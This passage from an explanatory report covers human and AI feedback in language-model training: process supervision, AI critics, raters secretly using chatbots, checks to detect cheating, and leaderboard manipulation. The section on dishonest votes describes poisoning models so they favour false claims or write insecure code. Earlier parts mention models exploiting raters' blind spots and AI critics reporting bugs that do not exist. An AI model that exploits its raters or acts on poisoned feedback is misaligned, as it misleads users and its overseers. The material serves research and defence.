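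Later work relies less on human labels where something else can check the steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels for steps in mathematical proofs on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A small verifier trained on these labels scored 5 to 18 points higher on four of five measures than one trained the same way on PRM800K, and 10 points lower on the fifth. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses no step labels in its training data. Its model judges each step and then the whole solution, and training rewards it only for the final verdict. Accurate step checks lead to better verdicts, so training reinforces them too. The method deliberately uses an effect that Uesato and colleagues had noticed by accident. It needed only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong, but somebody still has to know which solutions are right.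 Essays and advice usually have no such label, and often no clear steps.

### AI critics for raters

Another approach is to help raters find more errors in the time they have. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

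The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues warn that these could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

How much a critic helps depends on whether the rater checks its flags. Suppose raters working alone approve 48% of wrong programs, and a critic flags 80% of wrong programs and 30% of correct ones. A rater who accepts every verdict will approve only 20% of the wrong programs but will also reject 30% of the correct ones, and the reward model will be trained on those errors. A rater who checks each flag can discard many of the false alarms, since testing one suspected bug takes less time than searching a whole program. Raters under a tight time limit may skip that check, though, and their labels will then reflect the critic's judgment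 instead of their own.

AI-written explanations can also mislead raters. In Wen's question-answering test, the arguments served as advice about which answer to choose, and with the task-specific reward, raters who had both the arguments and the passage did worse than guessing. No group judged without the arguments, so we can't tell how much they contributed to this result. Still, a critic trained to win raters' approval would face the same incentive as the model it criticises. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of AI assistance haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues' 2022 work on critiques is an exception.

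### Written criteria

Criteria written by experts can direct a rater's limited time to what matters, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, but they don't guarantee that two raters will reach the same verdict. Uesato and colleagues told their raters precisely what counted as a major mistake, which was a step that states something incorrect or that someone would have to undo to reach the right solution. They still removed about 20% of the labels because raters disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. For their best model, the share of right answers with a wrong step was 6.8% if one rater's objection was enough to count a step as wrong, and zero if both raters had to object. The 3.4% in the table is the average of these two figures.

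If trained raters differ this much over school arithmetic, criteria for empathy or sound judgement need testing before developers use them in training. They may not be doing this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers did not report agreement between raters.

Giving AI judges criteria has had mixed results too. Williams and colleagues tried replacing their filter's general instruction to look for harm with a list of written principles, and also tried a five-point scale of harm. No version was clearly best across the settings. A filter can apply a principle only when it detects a possible violation, and a gentle suggestion to postpone a trip doesn't look like one.

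### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

An AI judge is cheap enough to check every output, so people's time is best kept for the outputs it is likely to get wrong. Suppose 60% of the judge's verdicts are high-confidence, and that 90% of those are correct, compared with 60% of the rest. People are correct 75% of the time on both groups. The judge alone would be correct on 78% of items, and people alone on 75%. Accepting the judge's high-confidence verdicts and sending the other items to people would raise accuracy to 84%, with 60% less human work than having people check everything. People would also have more time for each item, which should help most with errors that take a while to find.

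*RLTHF* (2025) aims to reduce the amount of labelling people do, on the grounds that heavy workloads cause mistakes. In one test, the researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels in two public datasets, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's scores, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other. Training with DPO on the altered labels produced better models than training on the originals. Many of the reversed labels must have been errors that the reward model could detect because it was more consistent than the raters. But it learned its standards from those same raters, so it can correct their occasional errors but not a mistake that most of them make.

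Sending people only the items an AI judge rates with low confidence works only if that confidence is a reliable guide to the judge's accuracy. AI judges often miss real fixes, particularly to errors they couldn't have repaired themselves, and confident, well-argued wrong answers are the most likely to escape human review. Developers can guard against this by giving people a random sample of the items the judge rated with high confidence, and enough time to check them properly.

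## How do people game the feedback?

Models can exploit raters' blind spots without anyone intending it, but people also corrupt feedback deliberately. Raters paid by the task can save effort by having a chatbot do the work. Users can vote dishonestly to spread a claim or promote a product, and developers can tune their models to do well on public voting sites. Researchers have measured raters' chatbot use and developers' tuning in practice, but the evidence on dishonest votes comes mostly from simulations. These show how much damage a few votes could do, but not how often people try it.

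### Raters who use a chatbot

Contractors who judge ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI are not allowed to use AI to do it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors. One said people lose the work over this "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work.

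To catch AI use, reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Under their instructions, they must judge the overall pattern and not tell suspects what gave them away. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation, or to use AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, told Cox that it removes people from the project if it confirms that they used AI.

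This reporting doesn't show how common the practice is. The projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, but Cox doesn't say how many were removed. The news site Futurism cites internal documents from Scale AI, another supplier of raters, that the magazine *Inc.* obtained. They describe gibberish, false information and GPT-written text in a project to train Google's systems in 2023 and 2024, but they don't show how common these were either.

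Early studies raised concern that many crowd workers were giving their tasks to chatbots. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. A classifier trained on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries labelled 33–46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on the threshold. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found a similar rate of about a third among 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for online studies. These rates may not hold for other tasks, because summarising a medical abstract is especially tempting to give to a chatbot.

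The best recent estimate is much lower. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 pieces of work they had submitted since December 2022. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, it helped with only 1% of submissions, and the rate didn't rise over time. The histories leave out other AI services, which most of these workers also used. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they may have relied on it more than the average worker.

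Suspected AI use also varies by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in mid-2025 and suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) used automatic detection and estimated the share at about 31% across studies run after 2022. None of these studies measured contractors who train AI models. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often in longer and better-paid tasks, so the rate could be higher in expert rating work.

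### What copied verdicts do to the data

When a rater copies a chatbot's choice, the label reflects the chatbot's preference rather than the rater's. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model, so copied labels may favour answers that resemble the chatbot's own.

Suppose people are evenly split between a plain style and a polished one, while a popular chatbot picks the polished one 90% of the time. If the chatbot supplies 1% of the labels, the polished style wins 50.4% of comparisons, and training with λ = 0.1 raises its share of outputs from 50% to 54%. If the chatbot supplies 30%, the polished style wins 62%, and its share of outputs rises above 99%. So it matters a great deal whether the true share of chatbot labels in rating work is closer to 1% or 30%.

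Answers copied from a chatbot can also look like good work. In the Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that AI-written summaries were much more alike than human ones (45.6% against 27.1% on a similarity score) and kept more of the important terms. A developer who keeps only the raters who agree with each other may therefore keep those who use the same chatbot.

Random clicking, like other random error, does less harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that halving the average reward gap required randomly swapping 16% of labels for one small reward model and 33% for a larger one. One contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, but doubted this made much difference among hundreds of raters. If one rater in 200 always picks the worse answer, the better answer's margin above 50% of the votes shrinks by only 1%.

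### Which checks catch dishonest raters

Each common check suits a different kind of cheating. The table shows what to expect from how the checks work.

| Check | Random clicking | Copying a chatbot's choice | Picking the worse answer on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with a known answer | Catches it | Mostly misses it | Catches it |
| Repeated items | Catches it | Mostly misses it | Misses it |
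| Time per item | Catches fast clicking | Mostly misses it | Misses it |
| Records of copying and pasting | Misses it | Catches pasted text | Misses it |

Suppose a company hides 20 known-answer comparisons among a rater's tasks and requires at least 14 correct. Someone who guesses has a 6% chance of passing, while an honest rater who is right 84% of the time has a 97% chance. A rater who asks a good chatbot would nearly always pass too. But in practice, AI users are often careless. Xu and Malkin included a comprehension question that current chatbots answered easily, and only 67% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. The researchers think some people used AI for written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

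Known-answer items are harder to write for preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference comparisons usually have no true answer, so a company can test raters only on clear-cut pairs. Repeating items avoids this problem, but honest people often contradict themselves, as PRISM's raters did. A strict consistency rule could remove honest raters and keep those who use chatbots.

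Response time was a poor way to detect AI use in Xu and Malkin's test. Suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, but this difference could be due to chance. Copy-and-paste records worked better and, together with a question about AI use, flagged every response that the researchers suspected after reading all the data. However, the researchers had derived the rule from the same data, and they never knew who had actually used AI. A rater who only clicks on the better answer also has nothing to paste. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's own AI detector doesn't cover.

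Efforts to stop workers from using AI have had mixed results. In the 2023 Prolific study, asking workers not to use AI and showing them the text as an image lowered estimated use from 28% to 16%. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, they suspected AI use in at least 27.5% of responses, far below the usual rate there. However, 29% of responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

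A rater's approval record is very weak evidence of honesty. Xu and Malkin accepted only workers with approval rates above 98%, including those on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions known to have broken an explicit AI ban. A record based on quality checks across many tasks might work better, because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Without those workers, the rate of AI-assisted submissions would have been 0.4% instead of 1%, but a platform would need to identify them in advance.

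Discarding bad work is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a language study that had to drop 23 of its 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $41 to $93. Some researchers use bad work anyway. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers surveyed had noticed AI-written responses in their data, and about one in seven of those 44 had used the responses without any special treatment.

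### How few dishonest votes can shift a model

Users aren't paid, so a dishonest user usually wants to change the model itself. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers in *LLM Hypnosis*. They mainly used KTO to train 7-billion-parameter models on a mix of this user's votes and ordinary feedback.

After training on 100 corrupted examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model picked a false financial headline in multiple-choice questions 73% of the time, up from 34% before. The number of corrupted examples mattered more than their share. According to the researchers, honest votes on other subjects don't contradict the false ones, so a larger dataset doesn't necessarily dilute them. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would miss the problem.

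The effect was much weaker when the model answered freely. In a preliminary test, it repeated a false claim in only 16% of answers, even though half of its 10,000 training examples were corrupted. It was easier to make the model write insecure code. When 200 of its 2,000 training examples were corrupted, 60% of its programs contained the flaw. The experiment assumed that the developer trains on users' votes without filtering out suspicious ones. Commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

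Losses designed for random labelling errors may not help here, because these votes all push training in the same direction. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence for DPO that doesn't need to identify the false labels. In the simple models its theory covers, the effect of flipping a label depends only on λ and on how different the model's representations of the two answers are. A developer can therefore calculate the effect of flipping each pair's label before training. If an attacker could flip at most K labels, the developer removes the K pairs with the largest effect, or gives them less weight.

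Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have a leverage of 1 and the rest have at most 0.3. Flipping those 100 labels could shift the average training update by 0.01. Once the developer removes these pairs, 100 flips elsewhere can shift it by at most about 0.003. But the removed pairs contain the sharpest contrasts, so removing them also changes the model when nobody has cheated. Yang and colleagues tested this defence mostly on simple models, and it hasn't been shown to protect a full chatbot.

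Limiting each person's influence is a more direct defence. If no account could contribute more than ten examples, an attacker would need ten accounts to supply 100. The limit only works if accounts are hard to create. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 41% of the Mechanical Turk responses came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean some people were working together or using several accounts.

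### Dishonest votes on public leaderboards

Votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) also decide how models rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated dishonest voting using the site's past votes. Moving a top-five model one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and fewer than 1,000 in six of eight cases. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also found that hundreds of votes could raise a model's rank.

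A few votes can change which model ranks first, partly because leading models can be nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would rarely change the result.

An attacker needs many more conversations than votes, because the site picks models at random and the target seldom appears. The 163 votes required about 10,000 conversations. Limiting each account to 50 conversations a day would mean the attack took one account about 200 days, or 200 accounts one day. Requiring logins and CAPTCHAs, which test whether a visitor is human, also makes an attack harder. In the simulation, a search for unusual voting patterns caught crude attackers but missed those who imitated ordinary voters. None of these defences would stop someone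 who could hire enough people. The site's operators said in early 2025 that they knew of no real attempt.

### Developers who tune for the vote

Developers can gain an advantage on a voting site without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several unreleased models privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested at least 27 models this way shortly before it released Llama 4.

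Publishing only the best score of several variants rewards luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, and a 20-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons. Real variants differ, so choosing the best one also selects for what voters like. Their paper gives inconsistent estimates of the total gain, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.

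In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with an arena score from an experimental chat version that differed from the model it released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference, and that LMArena was updating its policies. LMArena also disputed the analysis in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the site, as they acknowledge. The paper recommends that the site publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many variants a company can test at once. It also recommends that the site show models more evenly, remove open and proprietary models at the same rate, and list every model it removes.

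### When votes become training data

Developers also get data by having their models on the site. Companies that run their own models can keep every prompt the site sends them, while others can request a fifth of the data involving their models, including the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19% of the site's data and OpenAI 20%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) together received 30%.

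To measure the value of this data, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures. As the share of arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model on Arena-Hard, which uses prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Some of the gain may come from repeated questions, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. An AI judge decided the wins, so the test doesn't show how human voters would have responded.

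Developers can also train reward models on the published votes, and Movva and colleagues found that these models can pick up voters' dislike of refusals. Dishonest votes could influence models in the same way, even ones that have never appeared on the site. The site's rankings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same voters would supply both the training signal and the test.
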